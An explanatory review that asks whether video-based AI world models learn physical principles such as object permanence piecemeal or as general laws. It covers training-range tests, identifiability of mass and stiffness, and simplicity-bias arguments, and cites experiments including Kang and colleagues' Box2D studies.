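# Do AI world models learn physical principles piecemeal, and how can it be tested?

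## What it means to learn a physical principle piecemeal

A world model is an AI system that has learned to predict future or missing states of an environment from the states it observes, sometimes with an action as an extra input. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Laboratories now train such systems on video and hope to use them to plan the actions of robots and vehicles. This depends on the systems having learned some physics, such as that unsupported things fall or that a ball still exists after it rolls out of view.

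A model can score well in one kind of scene without having learned such facts in general form. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed Nvidia's video model Cosmos-Predict1-4B clips in which an opaque box closes over a ball and opens again one or two seconds later. When the box had stood still, the model gave a higher probability to the ball being present than it did in control clips where a ball had left the picture as the box closed. When the box had slid along with the ball inside, the probability was no higher than in the controls.

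A person would understand both clips using one fact, that a hidden object still exists and moves with its container. The model may not have learned this as a general principle, but instead learned several narrower regularities, one of which covers still boxes. Other causes could produce the same two results, though, and much of the difficulty in this subject is telling the possible explanations apart.

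### Kinds of world model

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, divide the literature into work that builds internal representations of how the world operates and work that predicts its future states. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, finds the term used both for explicit models of dynamics, which a planner can run forward, and for predictive regularities inside a network that has no separate dynamics function. For questions about physics, it is more useful to sort the systems by what they learn to predict, because this determines where a failure can arise.

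A video generator outputs pixels, usually by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to real clips and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new clip. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained networks of this type in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. One component, which they kept fixed, compresses the video. A second learns to denoise the compressed video given the opening frames, and so learns which continuations are probable.

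A latent predictor predicts features of a video, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, instead of pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns small blocks of video into features, and a predictor. Training hides part of a clip, and the predictor uses the visible blocks to predict the features of the hidden ones. A slowly updated copy of the encoder provides the correct features. VideoMAE, an older model, also fills in hidden blocks, but it reconstructs their pixels.

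Cosmos-Predict1-4B is a next-token video model that works much like a language model. A tokenizer converts the clip into discrete symbols from a vocabulary of 64,000, and the model learns to predict each symbol using only the ones before it, whereas V-JEPA 2 can use frames from both sides of a gap.

Some models are trained without video. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the later coordinates of planets and their suns from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Such a model is artificial, but experimenters can rule out misread pixels as a cause of its errors.

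Researchers disagree about whether text-to-video systems count as world models. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, exclude them because they take in no rich perceptual input and do not interact with an environment. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, treats video generation as a direct pathway to world models.

### Principles, settings and patches

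A physical principle is a regularity that holds across objects, appearances and situations. One example is uniform gravitational acceleration, which is the same for a fast ball and a slow one. Other examples are object permanence (hidden objects still exist), continuity (objects move along connected paths, without jumping) and solidity (two solid objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time).

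A setting is one kind of situation in which a principle applies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 programs that render test scenes, which show how object permanence can be divided into settings. In some scenes, an object passes behind an occluder and must emerge on the far side. In others, a moving cover hides a still arrangement and then uncovers it, or an object sits inside a container that may move, turn or change places with another. Within each family, they distinguish structural features, which define the physical problem, from surface features. The number of objects, their path and the configuration of the occluder are structural, while colour and lighting are surface features. A scene with a red ball behind a screen and the same scene with a blue ball therefore belong to one setting, though a model may well handle them differently.

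A model has patchy competence if its observed behaviour obeys a principle in some settings and violates it in others. The failures must depend on the setting. A generator that lets objects pass through each other in one clip out of ten, whatever the scene, is unreliable but not patchy. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture statistical regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That description would fit both a patchy generator and one that fails at the same rate in every setting.

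One explanation of patchy competence is that the model learned piecemeal, acquiring separate regularities for separate settings and no shared principle. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their planetary model recovered "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model". Quanta Magazine describes a case from outside physics, in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The model had a large stock of corner-by-corner rules and lacked a consistent street map that would have let it route around the obstructions.

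Researchers choose how finely to divide the settings, and that choice can determine whether they conclude that a model learned a principle piecemeal. Zhang and colleagues regard the moving container as a more demanding form of permanence, because the object's location changes whenever the container moves. On that view, the sliding box tests both whether the model has learned that the ball still exists and whether it has learned that contents move with their container. A model could have learned the first fully and not the second, and its scores would look as if it had only partly learned permanence.

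### Three senses of "piecemeal"

"Piecemeal" can describe the course of training, in which a model masters one setting after another. It can also describe the scope of the finished model, which applies the principle in only some settings. Or it can describe the mechanism, in which separate internal circuits (groups of units that jointly carry out a computation) handle separate settings. None of these claims implies another.

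A model can learn a principle piecemeal and still end up applying it generally. If the training clips contain many screens and few boxes, the model may learn to handle screens early and boxes late, but handle both by the end of training. It may even use one circuit for both, which came to cover more cases as the encoder got better at detecting containers. The opposite is also possible in principle: a model's scores may rise together in several settings without the model ever extending the principle to the rest.

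The scope of a network's success also doesn't establish whether it uses one mechanism or many. Suppose a network has a single circuit for tracking hidden objects, but its encoder often misses small, pale ones before they disappear. Its scores will be uneven even though it uses the same circuit throughout. Another network, with a separate circuit for each of the forty settings in the test suite, will have uniformly high scores, and only a test in a forty-first setting would distinguish it from a network with one general circuit.

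Different claims about piecemeal learning need different evidence. To show that a model learned a principle setting by setting, researchers need copies of the model saved during training. To show how widely the finished model applies the principle, they need its scores for each setting, because an average hides differences between settings. To show the mechanism behind its predictions, they need to examine the network's internal activity, and preferably alter it to see whether the predictions change.

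### What the two hypotheses predict

Kang and colleagues give a compact statement of what a model would have to learn. Let $z$ be the physical state of a scene, for instance the position and velocity of a ball. A law $F$ governs how the state changes, so that from one frame to the next

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \delta F(z_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the time between frames. A rendering function $R$ then turns each state into an image, $I_t = R(z_t)$. For a thrown ball with horizontal position $x$, height $y$ and velocities $v_x$ and $v_y$, the state is $(x, y, v_x, v_y)$ and the law is $F = (v_x, v_y, 0, -g)$. The same $g$ applies at every speed, and $F$ contains no term for the ball's colour. A model with the general principle has in effect recovered $F$. A model that learned piecemeal has a collection of local approximations, each of them good near the clips that gave rise to it.

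The difference should show when test cases move away from the training data. Kang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. An in-distribution test uses new cases from the same range as the training cases. Both hypotheses predict success on this test, so it cannot distinguish between them. A combinatorial test presents familiar elements in new combinations. In one of their experiments, each clip contains four of eight possible objects, which allows 70 selections, and they trained on 60 and tested on the other 10. An out-of-distribution test uses values or elements outside the training range, such as a ball faster than any in the training data.

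| Change from training | General principle | Separate regularities |
|---|---|---|
| New values, such as a higher speed | Error stays near its in-distribution level | Error grows outside the training range |
| New combinations of familiar elements | Elements interact correctly | Success depends on a similar combination in training |
| New objects | Appearance makes no difference to the motion | Success follows resemblance to training objects |
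| New tasks, such as forces in place of positions | A few examples suffice, and the answers follow the law | The model fits the examples and extrapolates by some other rule |
| Training on a single setting | Scores rise in other settings too | The gain stays where the training was |

Tests on new tasks examine a model's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when the data allow many. A few examples never determine a unique rule, so the model's answers on other inputs show which kind it tends toward. Vafa and colleagues test this by adapting the model to many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the physical state, then comparing its answers on inputs it has not seen. The model should give the same answer for inputs that correspond to the same state and usually different answers for inputs that don't.

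*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) illustrates the contrast with Kepler's geometry, which fits the paths of the planets, and Newton's laws, which give the mechanism behind them. The table leaves out the possibility that a model learns a general rule without learning the mechanism. Kepler's rule isn't piecemeal, since it covers every planet, but a model that had learned it could do well on new orbits and still be unable to predict forces. A model that fails a new task may therefore have learned a general regularity of a different kind from the one the researcher had in mind.

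The other predictions need care too. With enough training examples, local approximations may lie so close together that new combinations fall between them and come out right. Training on a single setting needs the most care. Clips of a ball in a still box are consistent with object permanence, but also with a cruder rule that a hidden object stays where it was last seen. That rule gives the right answer for the still box and the wrong one for the sliding box, so we would learn little from a failure to transfer unless the training clips also ruled it out. Whether anything like this rule explains the Cosmos result is an open question.

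### Other explanations of uneven scores

A model may hold a general principle and still score unevenly, because its predictions also depend on other things, such as reading the scene correctly. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning with video, reports lower scores on real-world cases than on simulated ones, although the same laws govern both, and attributes the drop mainly to failures to locate and track objects. That explanation is plausible, but a model that had learned separate regularities might also do worse on real footage if it had learned them from a different kind of scene. Kang and colleagues partly ruled out misread scenes as an explanation for their own results by checking that the fixed compressor could encode and decode their clips accurately.

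Short memory is another possible explanation. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between "stateless" video architectures and the classic theory of world models, in which a model carries a state of the world forward through time. If the last view of the ball has dropped out of the frames a model can use, the model cannot recover the ball, whatever principles it has learned. Success should then fall the longer an object stays hidden, at about the same rate in every setting. In the Cosmos comparison, both boxes stayed closed for the same lengths of time, so a time limit alone does not explain the contrast.

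Errors can also build up over a rollout, a long prediction made by feeding a model its own earlier outputs, because each mistake becomes part of the input to the next step. For example, a small error in a ball's speed can make it hit the edge of an opening and bounce back when it should have passed through. After that, the model may apply the right law to the wrong state. *Apple-π* reports that cases involving several laws are generally harder than cases involving one, and links this to weakness in carrying the state from one law to the next. A researcher can check for accumulated error by resetting the model to the true state partway through the rollout.

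The last possible source of error is the readout, the procedure that turns a model's output or internal activity into a score. For generated videos, Kang and colleagues locate each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels and then compute its velocity. They ran the same procedure on the true videos to measure how much error it introduces by itself. Without such controls, readouts can go badly wrong. VideoMAE's training target adjusts each patch of the image for its own brightness and contrast, so all flat patches look alike. When Xie and Alanwar tested it with an untextured ball, their readout detected a ball in most cases even where the model had never been shown one, and they had to give the ball a checked pattern.

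Probes, which are small classifiers or comparisons that read information from a model's internal activations, have a similar weakness. Vafa and colleagues point out that several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and an ordinary probe does not show which one the model uses. A probe may therefore detect a principle that plays no part in the model's predictions. Readouts from the output may have the opposite problem and miss a principle the model does use.

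### Violation of expectation

Infants cannot report what they expect, so developmental psychologists measure what surprises them. In a violation-of-expectation test, the researcher shows a possible and an impossible event and compares how much each surprises the subject. Infants are taken to be more surprised by the event they look at longer. For a model, surprise measures how far its prediction differs from what the video then showed. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes pairs of scenes that have the same objects and occluders and differ in a single event, such as a ball that rolls behind an occluder and never comes out. Clutter or poor image quality should then affect both scenes about equally and largely cancel in the comparison. A cue that accompanies only the impossible event, such as a sudden change in the amount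 of motion on the screen, will not cancel. Similarly, an infant may simply prefer the look of one scene, which psychologists try to make less likely by first showing the infant similar scenes until the novelty wears off.

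## Why training by prediction should produce uneven physical knowledge

Developers train a world model by showing it clips, comparing its predictions with what followed, and adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures its average error. They do not give it the laws of physics, and learning those laws is only one way to reduce the error, so there are good reasons to expect uneven physical knowledge. However, one law is simpler than many separate rules, which is a serious argument against expecting unevenness.

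### Many functions fit the same drops

Suppose a model has learned from two drops, from heights of 1 m and 2 m. Without air resistance, a fall from height $h$ lasts $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, so with $g = 9.81$ m/s² the drops last 0.452 and 0.639 seconds. A model that had learned this formula would predict 0.553 seconds for a drop from 1.5 m. A model that averaged the two times would predict 0.545 seconds. The gap is about a quarter of one frame in a video at 30 frames per second, so the two models would generate almost identical clips.

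A fall from 8 m lasts 1.277 seconds. A model that copies the time of the nearest known drop predicts 0.639 seconds, half the true value. A model that extends the straight line through the two known points, the same line that gave the average at 1.5 m, predicts 1.761 seconds, which is too long.

This is a case of underdetermination, in which several functions fit the data equally well. More drops from the same range don't help. If the training heights are 10 cm apart between 1 and 2 m, drawing straight lines between neighbouring drops predicts fall times within 0.0002 seconds of the law. Accuracy within the training range therefore can't show whether a model has learned the law or stored individual cases. Training can hardly favour the law either, because switching from stored cases to the formula would barely reduce the loss.

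Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, describe a similar choice for visual concepts. A person can identify a cucumber by checking it against a description (green, long, cylindrical) or by comparing it with one they have seen before. Comparison with known examples, which some researchers call case-based generalization, works well where those examples lie close together.

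A model trained by prediction can fail abruptly outside its training range. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, starts from the fact that networks trained to add 16-digit numbers fail on 32-digit numbers. Wei argues that if a rule has no exceptions, a network with less than 100% accuracy must have learned something else. That standard is too strict for video, where a model that has learned the right law may still make errors because it misjudges the height of a drop.

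### Small effects and rare events

Learning a regularity lowers the loss more when the regularity matters often and prevents large errors. If it matters in a fraction $p$ of the training clips, and learning it lowers the loss on those clips from $b$ to $a$, the average loss falls by $p(b-a)$. For some physical facts, both $p$ and $b-a$ are small.

A pixel loss measures how far a predicted image is from the true one, whether or not the error breaks a physical principle. For example, a white block 20 pixels square covers 0.6% of a black frame of 256 by 256 pixels. If the block passes behind a screen and a model leaves it out of the frame where it should reappear, the squared error is the same as if the model had made the whole frame too bright by 8% of the full range. Only the missing block violates object permanence. A latent predictor's loss compares features instead of pixels, but it still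 depends on how much an event changes those features.

Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJAM*, tested whether a pixel loss neglects motion. They added noise to 35,000 training videos and measured a video generator's loss with the frames in order and then shuffled. Shuffling made almost no difference up to about step 60 of 100 in the generation process, although those steps determine the clip's coarse motion. When they also trained the model to predict each pixel's movement between frames, the loss became very sensitive to shuffling, and the generated motion became more coherent without any new training data. This suggests that the training objective is one cause of incoherent motion. A lack of training examples could not be the only cause, because the original generator also made joggers step twice on the same leg, and jogging is common in its training data. However, more coherent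 motion is not necessarily physically correct, since a model could learn smooth movement without learning that objects are solid.

Frequency is the subject of the quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities appear suddenly. They assume that prediction breaks down into discrete skills, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. They also assume that the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common skill matters in a fraction $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of examples. If each skill requires at least $\tau$ relevant examples, a network with $D$ training examples learns skill $k$ only when $Dp_k \geq \tau$. The number of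 skills it learns is then

$$n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

For a rare physical event, the condition becomes $D \geq \tau/p$. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill needs 1,000 relevant clips, that one clip in a thousand shows a ball rolling behind a screen, and that one in a million shows a ball being moved inside a closed box. A training set of 100 million clips then contains 100,000 examples of the first event and 100 of the second. The model learns to handle the screen but would need a billion clips to learn the moving box.

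The gap would be hard to detect from the average loss. In the quantization model, the excess loss (the part that further learning could remove) is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of learned skills. Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 0.083 for one family of language models, so doubling the number of learned skills would remove less than 6% of the excess.

The calculation assumes that the screen and the moving box require separate skills. If a network could learn object permanence as one skill, every clip with a hidden object would count towards the same threshold, and the network would need few examples of the moving box. The quantization model predicts that rare skills are learned late, but it takes the division into skills as given, so it doesn't determine whether object permanence is one skill or many.

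Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The network learned the subtasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, but the researchers had designed them to be separate skills. The pattern was less clear in real language, where predictions of most words improved at several model sizes. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

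Later work supports the predicted order better than the predicted timing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two tasks of this type, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. In their simplified model of training, the delay depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent, learning time grows in proportion to rarity. With an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, it levels off at about twice the time for the common task. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls in between. But a better optimizer doesn't supply missing examples. The scaling law in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that repeated passes over the same data create no new rare skills.

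Frequency isn't the only thing that determines the order of learning. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked performance on 91 simple tasks while models from four families were trained. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order (the mean rank correlation was 0.81), and they mostly learned composite tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, after the component tasks. If video models behave similarly, they should master a ball in a still box before the harder case of a ball in a moving box. Common clips may also help models learn rare ones, since *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that broad training can provide the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

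### Appearance as a substitute for mass and force

Bowling balls are heavy and balloons are light, so in ordinary video an object's appearance predicts how it will respond to a push about as well as its mass does. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it correlates with the right answer in the training data without causing it. A model that relies on a shortcut can fail even in a familiar scene at a familiar speed if one thing has changed, for instance if the bowling ball is hollow.

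Not every shortcut is a defect, though. If nothing has touched the ball before the model has to predict its motion, appearance may be the only evidence of its mass, and an ideal predictor would use it. But if the ball then bounces off a skittle like a light toy, the collision is better evidence than appearance, and a model that represents mass should change its forecast for the next collision. Training gives the model few occasions to learn this, because if appearance leads to the right forecast in 99 clips out of 100, inferring mass from a collision can improve the forecast in only one.

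The shuffling result in *VideoJAM* is consistent with this account, because shuffling the frames would have little effect on a generator that depends mainly on colour and texture. Experimenters can remove the shortcut by making heavy and light objects look the same.

### Quantities that the inputs or targets leave out

A heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate in a vacuum, so no number of videos of such falls would reveal their masses. A quantity is identifiable if the observations determine its value. If they don't, no inductive bias will help a model learn it from those observations.

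Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, compare what the observations contain with what a model learns from them. In POKEWORLD, their simulated environment, a robot finger pushes an object around a two-dimensional arena. The objects look identical but differ from episode to episode in mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and contact stiffness $k$. The velocity $v$ of the object follows

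$$m\dot{v} = f_c - \gamma m v + f_w, \qquad |f_c| = k\,d^{3/2},$$

where $f_c$ is the force from the finger, $f_w$ the force from the walls, and $d$ the depth to which finger and object overlap. Drag sets how quickly a gliding object slows, whatever its mass. Mass sets how much a given push changes its velocity. Stiffness sets the height and duration of the force peak at contact, but hardly alters the motion.

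To estimate how much of each quantity could be recovered from the sensor data, Tan and colleagues first trained an ordinary network with the true values as labels. They next trained latent predictors of about five million parameters on 4,000 episodes, varying which signals each model received and which it had to predict. They then fitted a linear probe to each trained model. The scores below are $R^2$ values on stretches of motion that include contact. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

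| Inputs | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Later features | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Later features | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Later features, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Later features, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | True values (reference network) | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

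Stiffness could not be read from a model that received the touch signal without having to predict it, while a model that had to predict touch from images scored 0.43 for stiffness. The reference network recovered nothing about stiffness from the object's visible path and the finger's commands, so the model that predicted touch must have used other evidence in the images, perhaps the finger's movement. The reference scores come from one network and are not upper limits.

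Tan and colleagues use the loss to explain why a model's prediction targets affect what it learns. A model minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the outcomes consistent with its information, so encoding a quantity lowers the loss only if it shifts that average. Stiffness shifts the peak force much more than it shifts the object's position. They checked this by reducing the weight of contact frames in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, and the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. The prediction horizon matters for a similar reason, because velocity barely changes the next frame but greatly changes the sixteenth. A probe for velocity scored 0.30 in image-only models trained to predict one step ahead, and 0.64 when the models were also trained to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead.

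On free glides, the reference network recovered drag almost perfectly from images alone, while the linear probe of the world model with all signals scored well below that. Yet the same model forecast shorter glides when drag was higher, at almost exactly the right rate (1.04 times the true slope). The model therefore used drag without representing it in a form that the probe could read well. In another model, trained with extra targets chosen to bring out each quantity, the probe could read drag almost perfectly on glides, but the model forecast *longer* glides when drag was higher.

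Mass had little influence on the forecasts. In a version that also received the object's position and velocity, the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only 5% as strongly as in the simulator. Even when Tan and colleagues supplied the true values, the figure rose only to 56%. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the training objective. When they froze the model with extra targets and trained a new output network on it, the error in the predicted effect of a push was 0.34 if the network was trained to predict future features and 0.19 if it was trained to predict the effect itself.

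Recordings of real robots gave a similar result for force. When force was both an input and a target, a probe recovered it on unfamiliar tasks with a score of 0.88. When force was only an input, the score fell below zero, although an untrained network with the same inputs had scored 0.91. Training on the other targets had made force harder for the probe to recover. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) reports a comparable gap for the orientation of a robot's gripper. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the true orientation was at most 0.11 in two models not explicitly trained on the robot's physical state, and 0.98 in one that was.

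POKEWORLD is small, and Tan and colleagues accept that larger models may do better. Still, it gives a reason for caution about failures in video models. A model trained only on images that confuses stiff and soft objects hasn't necessarily learned contact piecemeal, because representing stiffness may never have helped it predict its training data.

### The argument for a shared law

Networks may tend to learn simpler functions (a simplicity bias), whereas the argument so far has assumed that a network is as likely to learn one function as another if both fit the data equally well. The formula for falling time contains one constant, while a table of drops needs an entry for each height, so it grows with the range of heights. A network with a simplicity bias and limited capacity to store cases should therefore learn the shared law if its training data are diverse enough to make the table long.

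Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made this argument quantitative and tested it on small transformers. In one task, the model sees a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. Training uses $D$ different urns. The model can memorize these urns and infer which one produced the sequence, or it can estimate the mix of balls from the sequence itself, which works for any urn. Memorizing gives better predictions for the training urns, but it requires a more complex solution as $D$ grows.

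In simplified form, their theory implies that memorizing prevails once

$$N\,(L_{\text{general}} - L_{\text{memorized}}) > C_{\text{memorized}} - C_{\text{general}},$$

where $N$ is the effective amount of training, $L$ the loss of each strategy and $C$ its complexity. The full version predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. With few urns, the transformers memorized, and with many they generalized. At intermediate numbers, they generalized first and later went back to memorizing, because the small advantage in fit accumulates with training while the cost in complexity stays fixed. A model can therefore learn a general rule and lose it again.

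Diffusion models show a similar race between learning a rule and memorizing the training images. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained them on 36-pixel images that obeyed a hidden rule: the pixels form groups of a fixed size, and each group contains an even number of dark pixels. The time to learn the rule rose about tenfold with each extra pixel in the group, from roughly 1,000 training steps for pairs to 100,000 for groups of four. Models began to reproduce their training images after about $35N^{1.14}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of images, almost regardless of the rule. As a result, for groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorized them first and never learned the rule, while those trained on roughly 4,000 to 16,000 images learned it. No model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps.

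Most of the valid new images recombined groups that had appeared in training. Although this looks like piecemeal learning, it doesn't show whether the network had learned the rule or a list of valid patterns. Groups of six have only 32 valid patterns, and a few thousand training images contain all of them, so a model with either the rule or the list would generate the same images.

### When each prediction holds

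The simplicity argument depends on what is simple for a network, which can differ from what is short to write down. For example, the rule "an even number of dark pixels" is as short for nine pixels as for two, but it can be harder for a network to learn with nine. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) compares rules for cellular automata, which are rows of cells where each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Each rule is defined by a table of eight entries, yet under the same training settings, networks quickly generalized on Rule 110 and had great difficulty with Rule 150. A simplicity bias can also lead a network to learn a general rule of the wrong kind, such as Kepler's geometry instead of Newton's laws.

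The relevant measure of diversity is the number of settings, and a million clips of balls behind screens cover only one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), more varied training data slow memorization but hardly change how long the general circuit takes to form, so beyond a certain diversity the general circuit forms first. A further threshold probably reflects capacity, as the network runs out of room to encode separate tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that greater task diversity raises training error but improves performance on new tasks.

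*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a world model recognizing an environment from its training and learning the dynamics of a new one from recent observations. The paper's theory and experiments suggest that learning a new environment requires both diverse training environments and a long context, which lets the model use many past observations at once.

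Architecture can also force a network to apply the same rule at every position. Wei built a network that applies one local operation everywhere and repeats it until the result stops changing. After training on 16-digit additions, it added million-digit numbers without error. Wei knew in advance that the rule for carrying digits was local and the same at every position. Physical laws are also the same everywhere in space, but their effects vary across the image. A distant ball crosses fewer pixels per second than a near one moving at the same speed, and a hidden ball crosses none. Sharing an operation across the image therefore gives a video model only part of what it needs to apply a physical law uniformly.

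We should expect a model to learn a shared law when the law applies in many different settings, the inputs reveal the relevant quantities, errors in those quantities raise the loss, and the law is easier for the network to learn than the alternatives. The model is more likely to learn separate regularities when a setting is rare, the event changes little on the screen, or appearance already gives a good forecast. These conditions can differ between principles within a single model. Falling objects appear in many kinds of clips, while closed boxes being moved with objects hidden inside appear in fewer, so the model might learn gravity in a fairly general form but object permanence only in some settings.

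But the small experiments mostly compare learning a full rule with storing particular training examples or tasks, and they leave out piecemeal learning, which lies in between. A model might have one rule for screens and another for boxes, each of which works for any ball. Because such a model stores no individual clips, limited capacity would put little pressure on it to merge the two rules. That pressure would build only as the number of settings grew, and nobody has yet measured how many settings a video model needs before a single rule becomes the easier solution.

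## Experiments that control what physics a model sees in training

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial video generator was trained on. When it gets a scene right, it may have applied a physical law or copied a very similar clip. Some researchers therefore make the training videos themselves, so they know how much each test scene differs from them. Two detailed studies of this kind seem to contradict each other. Kang and colleagues concluded that video generators imitate the closest case in their training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found generators that reproduced a subtle property of pendulums that was barely visible in their training clips.

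### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues made their clips with Box2D, a two-dimensional physics simulator. Each clip has 32 frames, lasts 3.2 seconds and shows plain coloured balls in a space 10 units wide. The clips show one ball crossing the picture at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or one ball following a parabola under constant gravity. The model receives the first three frames and generates the rest. Those three frames are enough to determine the outcome because they show each ball's velocity and size, and mass depends only on size when all balls have the same density.

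Each model was trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips of one kind of motion and had 22, 90 or 310 million parameters. The training balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. In-distribution tests used new values from these ranges. Out-of-distribution tests changed the size, the speed or both, using smaller or larger balls and speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6 units per second.

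The error is the average difference between a ball's velocity in the generated clip and its velocity in the simulator. Measuring velocities from pixels contributes about 0.010 of this. For uniform motion within the training range, the smallest model with the smallest training set had an error of 0.022, and the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012, close to the measurement error alone. Outside the training range, that model's error was 0.427, about 35 times higher. A 456-million-parameter model did no better. More data didn't steadily reduce the error outside the training range either. As the mid-sized model's training set grew a hundredfold, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Errors for collisions and parabolas were also much larger outside the training range.

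Trouble reading velocities from the frames probably did not cause the errors. In a further experiment on collisions, Kang and colleagues gave the model the initial state as numbers along with the frames, and the out-of-distribution error rose slightly. Describing the state in words raised the error considerably. However, the model may not have been able to use numbers outside the training range, because they were also unfamiliar inputs.

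The models coped much better with new combinations. For this test Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall and knock into one another. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other objects, and each selection of four supplied 100,000 training clips. Ten people then judged, on first impression, whether the generated clips obeyed physics. These are the results for the 456-million-parameter model:

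| Selections in training | Implausible clips, familiar selections | Implausible clips, new selections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six selections already included every pair of object types, so the model had seen each pair interact and still failed on two thirds of the new scenes. The number of clips grew with the number of selections, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. But 600,000 clips were clearly enough for the familiar selections, so variety probably matters more.

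The 10% figure does not show that the model had learned how solid objects interact in general. With 60 of the 70 possible selections in training, every new selection differs by only one object from at least seven that the model has seen. Both hypotheses predict success on selections this similar to the training ones.

### Why Kang and colleagues call the models case-based

A case-based model continues an unfamiliar clip the way the most similar training clips continued. Kang and colleagues tested for this by leaving gaps in the training data. They trained a model only on clips of balls moving at constant speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When the model was given three frames of a ball moving at an intermediate speed, it continued the clip with the ball speeding up or slowing down towards a speed from the training set. When the researchers narrowed the gap, or filled part of it without increasing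 the total number of clips, most balls with intermediate speeds kept their speed.

For collisions, Kang and colleagues left square holes in the training grid of the two balls' initial speeds. Errors inside a hole stayed close to the in-distribution level, even when the hole was large, but errors beyond the outer edge of the grid were high. They take this as evidence of strong interpolation. However, a speed inside a hole still occurs in training, paired with other speeds of the second ball, whereas the missing speeds in the single-ball test never occur. The holes may therefore test new combinations of familiar speeds more than unfamiliar speeds.

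In one test, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and the test balls at 1 to 2.5. A model trained only on left-to-right motion made the slow balls move too fast. When the training set also contained mirror images of the clips, slow balls moving to the right sometimes reversed direction.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the mirrored clips were the closest match. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to +2.5 than to −2.5, so the match must depend on how the frames look to the model. In frames 128 pixels wide, a ball with speed 1 moves only about one pixel per frame, so the first three frames may show little of its direction.

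The researchers then asked which features of a clip determine the match. They trained models on clips in which two attributes always went together and tested them on the opposite pairings.

| Training clips | Test clip | What the model generated |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls, blue squares | Red square | A red ball |
| Small red balls, large blue balls | Large red ball | A smaller red ball |
| Slow red balls, fast blue balls | Slow blue ball | A faster blue ball |

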